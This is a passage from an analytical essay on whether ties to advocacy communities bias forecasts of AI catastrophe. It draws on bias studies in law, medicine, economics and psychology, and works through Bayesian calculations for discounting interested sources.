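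Each of these failed forecasts overstated the harm, but they are a poor sample because people remember loudly predicted disasters that never came. People are less likely to remember a forecaster who gave a real harm too low a probability, as the AI Digest respondents did for weapons. A fair count would start with every forecast of harm that a group made in a given year, before anyone knew the outcomes.

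Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict, which makes the forecasts look more exaggerated than they were. If OpenAI's caution led other people to prepare for machine-written spam, its prediction would look like a false alarm partly because the warning worked. This can't explain why Yudkowsky's forecast failed, because the technology itself never arrived.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

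A good record on capabilities supports only part of a forecast of extinction. Imagine a worried forecaster who gives a 50% chance that superhuman AI arrives by 2030, and a 40% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. A sceptic gives 10% and 1%. If a catastrophe requires superhuman AI, their overall estimates are

$$0.5 \times 40\% = 20\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times 1\% = 0.1\%.$$

If superhuman AI then arrives on time, the worried forecaster will have predicted the technology much more accurately than the sceptic. The worried forecaster's estimate should rise to 40% and the sceptic's to 1%, but the arrival alone doesn't show which estimate is right. The sceptic needs to revise the low estimate only as far as it depended on slow progress. Similarly, the tournament's superforecasters were wrong about how fast AI would improve, so their very low estimates of extinction probably need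 to rise, but nobody can calculate by how much from test scores.

In the tournament, the forecasters who were most accurate on the 38 resolved questions were about as worried about long-term risk as the least accurate, and the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for better tournaments, explains that debates about the distant future tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

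Some forecasts of catastrophe can be checked soon. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who responded to the November update by giving a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. If nothing like that happens by November 2027, the signed error will be +20 points, but even a correct 20% forecast would have an 80% chance of producing that error. And because people can score a forecast of human extinction only if they survive, every such forecast they score will appear too high.

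The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these problems make the numbers unfit for government use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. The second is to calculate from theory, as astronomers do when they use physics to work out the chance of an asteroid strike, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numbers that reasonable people can reject.

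They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Worried people are likelier to study the subject, and ordinary scoring barely punishes anyone who exaggerates a rare event. If the true chance of some event is 0.3% and a forecaster says 3%, the tenfold exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only

$$(0.03-0.003)^2 \approx 0.0007.$$

Detecting a bias toward alarm in forecasts of unlikely events would take a large number of similar questions. Even if 100 independent events each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be about a 5% chance that none of them happened.

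One reply is that governments can't avoid personal judgement. Officials deciding whether to prepare for a war or a new pandemic also lack a reliable frequency to consult, and they still have to decide how much to spend even if they refuse to write down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they don't ask governments to ignore AI. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, such as those worth having even if the danger of extinction is tiny.

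Another reply is that an unreliable forecast isn't necessarily too high. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 rests on personal judgement as much as an estimate of 20% does, so an official who discards the higher estimate should discard the lower one too. The argument that forecasts are too high is stronger against those of the movement's most worried members than against forecasts of AI progress, where the errors since 2022 have mostly been underestimates.

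Forecasts of smaller disasters can partly test whether forecasters err toward alarm, because people will survive to score them whichever way they turn out. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already forecasts some of these disasters. If the institute asked for forecasts over shorter periods and about many kinds of accident and misuse, it could learn within a few years whether worried forecasters overestimate how likely a capable AI is to become harmful.

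## How much interests change results in other fields

Nobody has measured how much ties to advocacy communities change AI risk forecasts. Researchers have measured the effects of other ties in law, medicine, economics and psychology, and their results give a rough idea of how much a client, an employer or a strong conviction can affect an expert's judgement.

### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

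In some American court cases, prosecution and defence each hire a psychologist to score how likely a sex offender is to offend again. The two experts use the same scoring instruments, yet each tends to give a score that favours the side that hired them. Working for one side could influence the scores, but lawyers also look for experts who already lean their way.

The forensic psychologist Daniel Murrie used a deception to remove this selection effect, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. They told some, chosen at random, that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The supposed prosecution experts tended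 to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of that size means that a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.85}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 73\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without any bias it would be 50%.

Murrie's team randomly assigned the experts to sides and collected the scores itself, so neither selection nor selective publication can explain the gap. This makes the experiment the best evidence that a tie can change an expert's judgement. The tie was also slight, since the experts received only a fee and some free training. But they knew exactly which answer would help their client, whereas a foundation that funds AI safety research may never tell its grantees what probability it hopes for, although they could probably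 guess.

Not all the experts were swayed, and those who were didn't seem to notice. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie's team later sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. When participants were asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, they typically named people in the opposite kind of job. So an AI forecaster's sincere assurance that a grant had no effect is weak evidence that the forecast was unaffected.

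### Drug companies

The largest body of evidence concerns financial interests. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), which combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies had favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 60% of the other studies had favourable effectiveness results, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

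Poor methods can't explain this. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments and at reporting outcomes in full, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reader using a standard checklist would therefore have missed the bias. But the sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies.

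Even when trials are well run, companies can make the published results more favourable. They can choose an easy test, such as a "noninferiority" trial, in which the new drug passes if it is not much worse than the old one. They can also leave disappointing results unpublished. Favourable results can have an innocent explanation too, since a company will usually pay for a large trial only if it already expects the drug to work. Cochrane's figures combine all of these effects, so we can't tell from them how much company money changes an individual scientist's judgement.

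Sponsors may affect a study's conclusions more than its numerical results. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched 25 sets of company-sponsored results with 25 independent sets, all from network meta-analyses, which pool trials to compare several treatments at once. All the sponsored analyses reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80% of the independent ones. The sponsored analysis reported the larger effect in 11 of the 18 pairs whose effect sizes could be compared, but the differences were too small to matter. A study of heart and circulation trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no link between company funding and effect size, but it could easily have missed one because only 12% of its trials had no company funding.

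The choice of statistic can also make the same bias look large or small. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) with only company funding and in 85 of 106 (80%) with mixed funding. Favourable results were therefore 1.15 times as common in the company-funded trials. The published odds ratio is 2.9, which could be misread as meaning that company money nearly triples the rate of favourable results.

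### Central banks judging their own policy

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks tried to stimulate their economies by buying large amounts of bonds, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). Economists at those banks then studied whether it had worked. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková et al., 2021) compared their findings with those of academics across 54 studies. On average, the studies found that QE had raised economic output by 1.57% at the peak of its effect. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported an effect 0.72 percentage points larger than papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors. All of the central bank papers reported a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did.

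Fabo and colleagues also looked for a motive, and found that central bankers who reported larger effects of QE on output later had better careers. An increase of one standard deviation in the reported effect went with a rise of about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. Researchers at Germany's Bundesbank, whose leaders opposed QE, found smaller effects than academics did. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, but if the difference is real, the bias depended on what the bank's leaders wanted and not simply on working at a central bank.

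The same pattern could arise if economists who believe in government intervention prefer to work at central banks, or if the banks filter which papers get published. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said that management always reviewed research papers before release.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, disputed the size of the gap, arguing that a few very large estimates had distorted it. For bond purchases worth 1% of GDP, the original method gives a gap of 0.152 percentage points in the effect on output. A method less sensitive to extreme values gives 0.041, and another gives almost exactly zero. But they confirmed the findings about careers and about central bankers' more positive language. Weale and Wieladek also have a stake in the question, because both used to work at the Bank of England and their papers are among the 54.

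Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied in a second paper, *Fifty shades of QE*, that the extreme estimates deserved full weight because policymakers had relied on them. Ben Bernanke had based a claim about QE's benefits on one of them while he was chair of the Federal Reserve. The paper also compared the two groups at different points in the range of estimates. Central bankers' estimates of the total peak effect on output were 0.77 percentage points higher near the bottom of the range and 1.87 points higher near the top, though most such differences were not statistically significant.

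Both sides may be right, because a typical central bank paper could be nearly unbiased while the most quoted ones are badly biased. AI risk forecasts could have the same problem, since journalists prefer a forecaster who says 80% to one who says 6%. In that case, a survey of everyone with movement ties would understate the bias in the forecasts that most people hear.

### Convictions without a sponsor

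People can also have a stake in an answer because they have long believed it. Psychologists have studied this in trials of psychotherapy, where the researcher often invented one of the treatments or trained in it. They call such a prior commitment researcher allegiance. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and results. If both are normally distributed, researchers with above-average allegiance to a therapy will get above-average results for it with probability

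$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.262)}{\pi} \approx 58\%,$$

compared with 42% for researchers with below-average allegiance.

Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, examined 29 comparisons between versions of a trauma therapy that are about equally effective. Researchers' allegiance explained 12% of the variation in results, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. This suggests that the link between allegiance and results doesn't arise only because good researchers become attached to therapies that work. However, Munder and colleagues judged allegiance from the published reports. Researchers who had just got a good result might have described the winning therapy more warmly, and so looked more committed than they had been at the start. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy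 outcome research* also warns against treating a correlation with allegiance as a proven cause.

In the 2013 analysis, the strength of the correlation between researchers' allegiance and their results depended partly on whether the people measuring it were themselves committed to the idea that allegiance causes bias.

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) seemed to avoid several of these problems. It used an earlier experiment in which 71 teams analysed the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The organisers asked the researchers about their views on immigration before they began and collected all 1,253 estimates, so journals could not filter the results. Teams that favoured immigration got more positive estimates than teams that opposed it. After adjustment for the researchers' disciplines,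 skills and experience, the gap was large enough to move an estimate from the 16th to the 63rd percentile. Five analytical choices, such as which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

This apparently strong evidence that convictions affect results through many small, defensible choices may not hold up. The unadjusted gap was only 0.033, compared with 0.085 after adjustment, and just nine teams opposed immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, say that a coding error had in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the theory. When they corrected it, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried, only the original and two close variants showed a significant effect, according to *No evidence of ideological bias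 in immigration research*. Borjas and Breznau had tried 883 versions and found an effect in 88% of them, though they used a looser standard of significance.

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Breznau and Borjas (2026) denied that their critics had found anything that required a correction. They also suggested that the critics were biased, because Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and declared every one unreliable. The critics may be biased, but that doesn't show whether the four teams belong in the analysis. Until someone else settles that question, the study is poor evidence for the size of any ideological bias.

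### Bias in a good cause

Drug companies and therapists gain personally from a favourable result, but critics of effective altruism often describe people who exaggerate a danger because they sincerely want to prevent it. In 2010 the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison called this "white hat bias". They defined it as distortion of research "in the service of what may be perceived as righteous ends", a definition quoted in *Is There an Academic Bias against Low-Energy Sweeteners?* They examined how later papers described two trials of cutting down on sugary drinks, and found that most overstated the evidence for a benefit.

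Cope and Allison's evidence concerns how researchers cite and circulate findings, so it mainly shows selection in what gets published. The original trials could be sound even if the literature built on them was misleading. The sweetener article suggests that nutrition researchers also risk stigma and exclusion from expert committees if they work with food companies, but it calls its explanations "pure guesswork". *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* extends the charge of bias to the debate about ultra-processed food. Such charges are obviously useful to food companies, but they could still be true.

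Experts with a good cause can also understate a risk. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2012) that climate scientists, whom sceptics have long accused of alarmism, have more often been too cautious, especially in the physical science reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that scientists who value restraint feel uncomfortable announcing something dramatic, even when the evidence supports it. Their examples include the loss of ozone over the Arctic. They also acknowledge some overestimates.

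Brysse and colleagues relied on case studies, so they can't say how large this bias is. Other climate scientists doubt that it is widespread. After a New York Times opinion article claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, Alexis Berg of Harvard replied on Science Feedback, a website where scientists check such claims, that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

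Public predictions of a climate apocalypse have a very different record. Those made before 2000 put it 22 years away on average, and those made since put it 21 years away. So the climate cause has produced both cautious official reports and repeated false alarms. The difference may lie in the audience. Overstating the danger is the bigger risk for someone who writes for a panel of sceptical colleagues, but supporters are more likely to object if it is understated. AI forecasters write for both audiences.

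### What carries over to AI forecasts

These studies measure different things, so nobody can simply average their results.

| Tie | Difference associated with it | Routes that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned side in court (Murrie and colleagues) | Up to 0.85 standard deviations in risk scores | Influence |
| Company sponsorship (Cochrane) | Favourable results 1.27 times as often | Influence, selection or filter |
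| Central bank job (Fabo and colleagues) | Effect on output larger by 0.152 percentage points; 0 to 0.041 by Weale and Wieladek's methods | Influence, selection or filter |
| Allegiance to a therapy (Munder and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.262 with results | Influence, selection or filter |
| Views on immigration (Borjas and Breznau) | 0.085 between opposed teams; no clear difference after Auspurg and Brüderl's correction | Influence of conviction, or differences in training |
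| Commitment to public health (Cope and Allison) | Most later papers overstated two trials | Mainly filter |
| Fear of seeming alarmist (Brysse and colleagues) | Understatement of unknown size | Influence or filter |

AI risk forecasts are probably more prone to bias than results in most of these fields. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis* (2011), a meta-analysis of 79 comparisons between psychotherapies, found that allegiance was more strongly associated with results when the methods were poor. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a similar pattern among expert witnesses. Even in a poor psychotherapy trial, patients either get better or don't, whereas someone estimating the chance of extinction has no such outcomes to check against and much more freedom in choosing a method. Funding led Holman and Bruner's simulated scientists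 to the wrong answer even though they were far more constrained than AI risk forecasters are.

The main reason to expect less bias is that AI forecasters argue in public and often let others score them. But the gap appeared among central bankers even though they also publish and their critics could easily get the data. None of these studies tested whether scoring reduces bias. If it does, it should help most with forecasts that come due soon, such as next year's AI test results, and least with the probability that a very capable AI would kill everyone. Any bias toward alarm would then be more likely to remain in estimates of whether capable AI would lead to catastrophe.

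Murrie's experiment offers the best basis for a rough estimate of influence, because it rules out the other routes. The largest gap, 0.85 standard deviations, was between two opposing sides. If both sides moved equally far from neutral, each moved by about 0.425. To apply this to probabilities, it helps to use log odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, because adding a fixed amount to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If forecasters' log odds have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an equally strong interest would multiply the odds they give by

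$$e^{0.425\,\sigma}.$$

At the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders, the middle half of the estimates ran from 14% to 50%, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 1.35 and a factor of 1.8. AI researchers in general disagreed more. On one version of the 2023 survey question, the median was 5% and 38% of respondents gave 10% or more, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 2.4 and a factor of 2.8. The smaller factor would raise a forecaster's estimate from 10% to 17%, and the larger would raise it to 24%.

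An effect of this size could explain a good part of the gap between the summit's median of 25% and the researchers' 5%, which is about a sixfold difference in odds. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group finished at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, about a 200-fold difference in odds. Most of that disagreement must come from something else, such as different priors, selection or a mistake on one side.

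A defensible range for the influence of a movement tie therefore runs from no inflation to roughly a tripling of the odds. The range includes no inflation because some of the effects in other fields shrank to almost nothing on re-examination, and because a forecaster who is afraid of sounding hysterical may even give too low a number. The upper end is a judgement based on the largest gap in Murrie's experiment, and the true effect could be larger. Using the largest gap is generous to the critics, but a career and a circle of friends may well affect people more than a lawyer's fee.

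Researchers could narrow this range by copying Murrie's design. They could pay forecasters to use the same file to estimate an AI system's danger, telling half that a safety charity had commissioned the work and half that an AI company had. Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group, slightly more than Murrie's team recruited. The experiment would measure only the effect of a client and not that of long friendships, which researchers can't randomly assign.

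## How far an author's motive should change a reader's belief

One possible answer is that an author's motive shouldn't change a reader's belief at all. A claim is true or false whoever makes it, and rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. For example, a forecaster who first warned about AI to impress a friend could still be right that AI could kill everyone.

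In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis invented a character, Ezekiel Bulver, to mock people who explain why their opponents hold a view instead of answering it. At the age of five, Bulver hears his mother dismiss his father's point about triangles with "you say that because you are a man". He concludes that he never needs to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain how they went wrong. Lewis called this Bulverism, and compared it to studying the psychology of a man who thinks he has a large bank balance. Only checking his sums will show whether he is right. If the sums are wrong, his wishes may help to explain the mistake.

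### Accusations that work in both directions

Lewis also noticed that both sides can use this trick, and defenders of AI risk forecasts make a similar objection. AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament were much more worried than superforecasters, and a user of the Effective Altruism Forum blamed the "giant financial and status incentive" for AI safety workers to exaggerate. Another user replied that AI developers gain money and status if people think the risk is low, so incentives could explain low forecasts in the same way. This kind of explanation would work just as well for nuclear war or climate change.

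Career choices that raise the average risk estimate among AI safety researchers may also lower it among general forecasters, because some forecasters who worry about AI leave to work on safety.

The sign-flipping objection is a good answer to anyone who uses motive to decide which side is wrong, as people on both sides did in the quarrel over Mechanize's and MIRI's pay. But it doesn't show that motives are irrelevant, because one side may have much more at stake than the other.

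### When a reader has to rely on the author's word

Lewis's example assumes that somebody can see the accounts. Suppose instead that the man is asking for a loan and the lender has only his word. The lender would be foolish to ignore how much the man wants the money. Most readers of AI risk forecasts are in the lender's position, because they can't check the forecaster's reasoning and have to decide how far to trust it.

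The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied how a layperson can choose between experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He argued that if a layperson has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other basis for choosing, the layperson should trust the other. These conditions seldom hold in the debate about AI, where people on both sides have interests.

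Goldman was more worried about biases that a whole field shares, because outsiders find these harder to detect than a payment to one person. If researchers habitually exaggerated their evidence to attract funding, for example, a second opinion from the same field would be little help. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and doubts that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified belief when experts disagree.

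Douglas Walton, who studied fallacies in everyday argument, held that attacking the arguer is sometimes reasonable. A witness's bias is a good reason to ask harder questions about the testimony. The attack becomes a fallacy when a critic uses it to avoid an argument that the audience could judge for itself.

### The size of the discount

Readers can use probability theory to calculate how far an author's motive should change their belief. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A reader multiplies the prior odds of the claim by this ratio to get the new odds. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) show in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that the ratio can include the reliability of a source, so readers don't need a separate rule for judging people.

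Suppose the claim is that the risk from AI is high, by some agreed standard. An impartial expert would sound the alarm with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.2 if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose there is a chance $m$ that the expert's motive would produce a warning regardless, and otherwise the expert behaves impartially. The likelihood ratio of a warning becomes

$$\frac{m+0.8(1-m)}{m+0.2(1-m)}.$$

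| Chance $m$ of a warning regardless | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |

Even a small chance of bias makes a warning much less informative. At $m=0.1$, the probability of a warning when the risk is high rises only from 80% to 82%, but the probability of a false alarm rises from 20% to 28%. Warnings are informative mainly because impartial experts seldom give false alarms, and a motive to warn makes false alarms more common.

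Results from medicine suggest what $m$ might be. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions but only 5% of company-sponsored ones did. If the two rates would have been the same without the companies' influence, then $0.38(1-m)=0.05$, and $m$ is about 0.87. Cochrane's much larger comparison implies about 0.4, if 60% of independent studies have favourable results. Both figures are probably too high as measures of influence, because they also include selection effects.

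The expert's skill matters as much as the motive. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If impartial experts would sound the alarm with probability 0.6 when the risk is high and 0.5 when it isn't, their warning would raise a 10% prior only to about 12%, and a motive with $m=0.5$ would reduce that to 11%. If nobody is good at forecasting extinction, the forecasters' motives should make little difference to what a reader believes.

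A strong argument can't fully make up for an unreliable source. Hahn and colleagues calculated how a reader should respond to increasingly strong evidence from a source with a 60% chance of being reliable. Even when the evidence had a likelihood ratio of about ten trillion, the reader's belief levelled off well short of certainty. The same limit applies to AI warnings. If the expert would never make a mistake when impartial, the warning's likelihood ratio is $1/m$. When $m=0.5$, the ratio is 2, so the warning can't raise a 10% prior above about 18%, however certain the expert sounds.

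People's intuitions seem to roughly follow this pattern. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues, including one in which a man says a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. They varied the number of experiments (one or fifty) and where he had read about them (the journal *Science* or a junk email). The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the difference was greater when the source was reliable. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, also found that people's ratings broadly fitted a Bayesian model.

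Readers may find it harder to ignore an accusation they have been told to disregard. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* (Bhatia and Oaksford, 2015) examines this problem in jurors who hear about a witness's bad character and then learn that the evidence was inadmissible.

### Total distrust

If the expert would certainly have given the warning anyway, $m$ and the likelihood ratio are both 1. The reader should return to the 10% prior, but go no lower.

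Some hostile critics seem to treat a warning from effective altruists as a reason to think AI is safe. That makes sense only if effective altruists are more likely to warn when the risk is low than when it is high. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a known liar, whose statements make the opposite more believable. But it is hard to see why worried forecasters would warn less if AI were dangerous.

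A reader sometimes has a better reason to lower their belief below the prior. Hahn has also studied how people can be "damned by faint praise". A job reference that mentions only punctuality and politeness can lower the reader's opinion of the candidate, because a referee with something better to say would have said it. Similarly, if an institute has spent ten years and a large budget on the case for AI risk and its best argument is still weak, a reader can reasonably suspect that no strong argument exists. The evidence is the lack of a strong argument, and the institute's motive makes that evidence stronger because the institute had every reason to look for one.

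Going back to the prior also removes less influence than it seems to. A reader who ignores today's warning is still relying on the people who wrote it if the reader's 10% prior came from their warnings last year.

### Statements against interest

Now suppose that an expert with a motive to sound the alarm says that the risk is low. The motive can't have produced this statement, so it came from the part of the expert's behaviour that is impartial. Its likelihood ratio is

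$$\frac{0.2(1-m)}{0.8(1-m)}=\frac{1}{4}.$$

The motive cancels out unless $m$ is exactly 1. A 10% prior falls to 2.7%, just as it would if an impartial expert had said the same thing. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later. Readers who suspect it of alarmism therefore had no reason to discount that change, but they did have a reason to discount its subsequent moves to earlier dates.

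The same reasoning applies to AI companies. An executive's warning should count in full if the executive benefits from playing risk down, but it should count for less if warnings make the company more valuable, as the hype theory holds. Readers have to decide whether the executive gains or loses from a warning before treating it as a statement against interest, and those who disagree about that will give the same warning very different weights.

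People who appear to speak against their own interest can still benefit in another way. A safety researcher who publicly concedes a small point may gain credibility for a larger claim, and an executive who leaves a company to warn about AI may be starting a new career. An apparent sacrifice removes the concern about motive only if the speaker gains nothing else by speaking.

### Many sources with one origin

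Suppose ten experts all warn of a risk, and each had a 50% chance of doing so whatever they believed. If their motives and judgements are unconnected, each warning multiplies the odds that the risk is real by 1.5. Together, the ten warnings multiply the odds by about 58, enough to raise a 10% prior to 86%.

If nine of the warnings just repeat the first, the reader has only one independent warning and should stop at 14%. Goldman made this point about a guru with obedient followers. A follower's agreement adds no information if the follower is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. This is true even of a follower who repeats the guru's opinion only 40% of the time, as long as the rate is the same in both cases.

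The result is stranger if the experts judge independently but share a motive, such as the same funder, that either makes all of them sound the alarm or affects none of them. With $m=0.5$, the likelihood ratio of ten warnings is

$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times0.8^{10}}{0.5+0.5\times0.2^{10}}\approx1.11.$$

Ten warnings now raise the prior only to 11%, less than one warning would. Even if the risk is high, ten impartial experts would all warn of it only about 11% of the time, so their unanimity makes the shared motive a more likely explanation. Real motives rarely work in this all-or-nothing way, but the example shows why some open disagreement makes a community's warnings more credible.

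*When experts disagree* (2006) rejects Goldman's general principle, arguing that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are unconvincing. The principle could fail if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. If 100 competent engineers each examined several forecasters' work and decided to trust the same one, the number of followers would be evidence of that forecaster's reliability, even if they all now repeat the forecaster's numbers exactly. So it matters whether people in the AI safety community compared several authorities before choosing whom to trust or trusted the ones they met first.

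*Trusting Expert Consensus* suggests the simpler test of discounting experts whose opinions a reader could have predicted from facts unrelated to the truth. A reader who knew only the guest list of the 2026 summit of AI safety leaders could have predicted that everyone would put the risk at 5% or more, but not who would say 14% and who would say 50%. Affiliation predicts whether someone considers the risk serious much better than it predicts their exact estimate.

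### Arguments that readers can check

Readers don't need to trust an argument's author if they can check its steps themselves. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate popular arguments against AI risk as numbered premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, and judge them without regard to who made them. One argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today, partly by increasing hype and investment. They reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

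Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so a reader could easily have predicted that the paper would find these arguments weak. But his employer has no effect on what the governor signed, which anyone can look up.

The employer may matter more to the choice of arguments. Swoboda and colleagues picked the three they believed were most popular, and popular arguments are often not the best. Even if the distraction argument succeeded, for example, it wouldn't show the risk of extinction is low. A sceptic could accept the whole paper and still think it left the strongest objections unanswered.

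The simple model fails here because it covers what an author concludes but not which evidence the author shows. Suppose there are ten findings about AI, five that each double the odds of high risk and five that each halve them, so that together they cancel out. An author who publishes only the alarming five multiplies the reader's odds by 32, which raises a 10% prior to 78%. The reader can confirm that each finding is correct and still be badly misled, so the reader also needs to find out what the author left out.

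The model also uses the same $m$ whether the risk is high or low. But if the risk is high, more people who study AI may become convinced of it and join the movement, so their ties are some evidence of danger as well as a possible source of bias. If $m$ is 0.6 when the risk is high and 0.4 when it is low, a warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 instead of 1.5, and raises a 10% prior to 16%.

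### Debunking a belief by its cause

Philosophers also debate what people should do when they learn where their own beliefs came from. G. A. Cohen noticed that he and most others who studied at Oxford accepted a certain distinction about meaning, and he thought he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. Someone who fears AI after reading Nick Bostrom at school, as Jacob Coxon reportedly did, could similarly wonder whether they would fear it if they had read a different book.

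Roger White doubts that discovering what led someone to a belief has any special power to undermine it. He thinks the discovery matters only if it provides an ordinary reason for doubt, such as disagreement among equally capable people. Katia Vavova argues that people should lose confidence when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Being unable to prove their reliability from scratch isn't enough, because nobody can do that about everything, and requiring it would force us to give up almost all our beliefs.

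By Vavova's standard, we could debunk a forecast by showing that people who learn about AI risk from friends usually overestimate the danger, but not just by showing that the forecaster learned about it that way. Since 2022, worried forecasters have more often underestimated progress in AI capabilities than overestimated it. There is no such record for extinction forecasts, so the debunking argument against them remains a suspicion.

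Nathan Ballantyne studied the more common case in which people debunk their opponents. People who dismiss an opponent as biased need some reason to think they are less biased themselves. That is hard to establish because of the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people typically rate themselves as less prone to common biases than others. They tend to judge other people's bias by their behavior, but their own by introspection, where they find no sign of it. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment seemed to have the same blind spot.

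This blind spot can lead two reasonable readers with the same prior and evidence to different conclusions. Suppose a safety researcher says the risk is high, a company scientist says it is low, and both have a true $m$ of 0.5. Their statements cancel out, so a 10% prior should stay at 10%. But a reader who likes the company sets the scientist's $m$ at 0.1 and the researcher's at 0.5, and lowers their estimate to 5%. A reader who likes the movement makes the opposite mistake and raises theirs to 18%. Both are right to discount an interested source, but they fail to discount the source they like by the same amount.

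Readers can't correct for an author's bias by trusting authors who agree with them. In computer simulations, artificial readers raised their trust in a source when its reports matched what they already believed and lowered it when they didn't. These readers ended up hardly more accurate than readers whose trust never changed, and none of them learned to recognise a consistent liar they had initially trusted. To estimate an author's bias, a reader needs evidence that doesn't depend on the reader's own opinion of AI risk, such as the accuracy of the author's earlier forecasts.

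## How to check a forecast by an interested author

Readers can check a single forecast without first deciding whether its author is biased. The steps below work equally well whether the forecast is alarming or reassuring.

1. Find the original statement and note the outcome, the period and any conditions.
2. Separate the parts that other people can check, such as data, trends and code, from the author's judgements.
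3. Change the judgements one at a time and see how far the result moves.
4. Look for an estimate of the same thing by people with different interests.
5. Find out what the author said before acquiring the interest.
6. Ask which findings the author would have been sorry to report, and whether the author has ever reported one.
7. Discount only the judgements, and use the same discount for both sides.

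### Taking a forecast apart

News reports often change what a forecaster said. On 9 September 2026, Axios described Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate as the chance of human extinction. Two weeks later on the same site, Scribner (2026) described it in *Enough predictions* as the chance of societal collapse, a much broader outcome.

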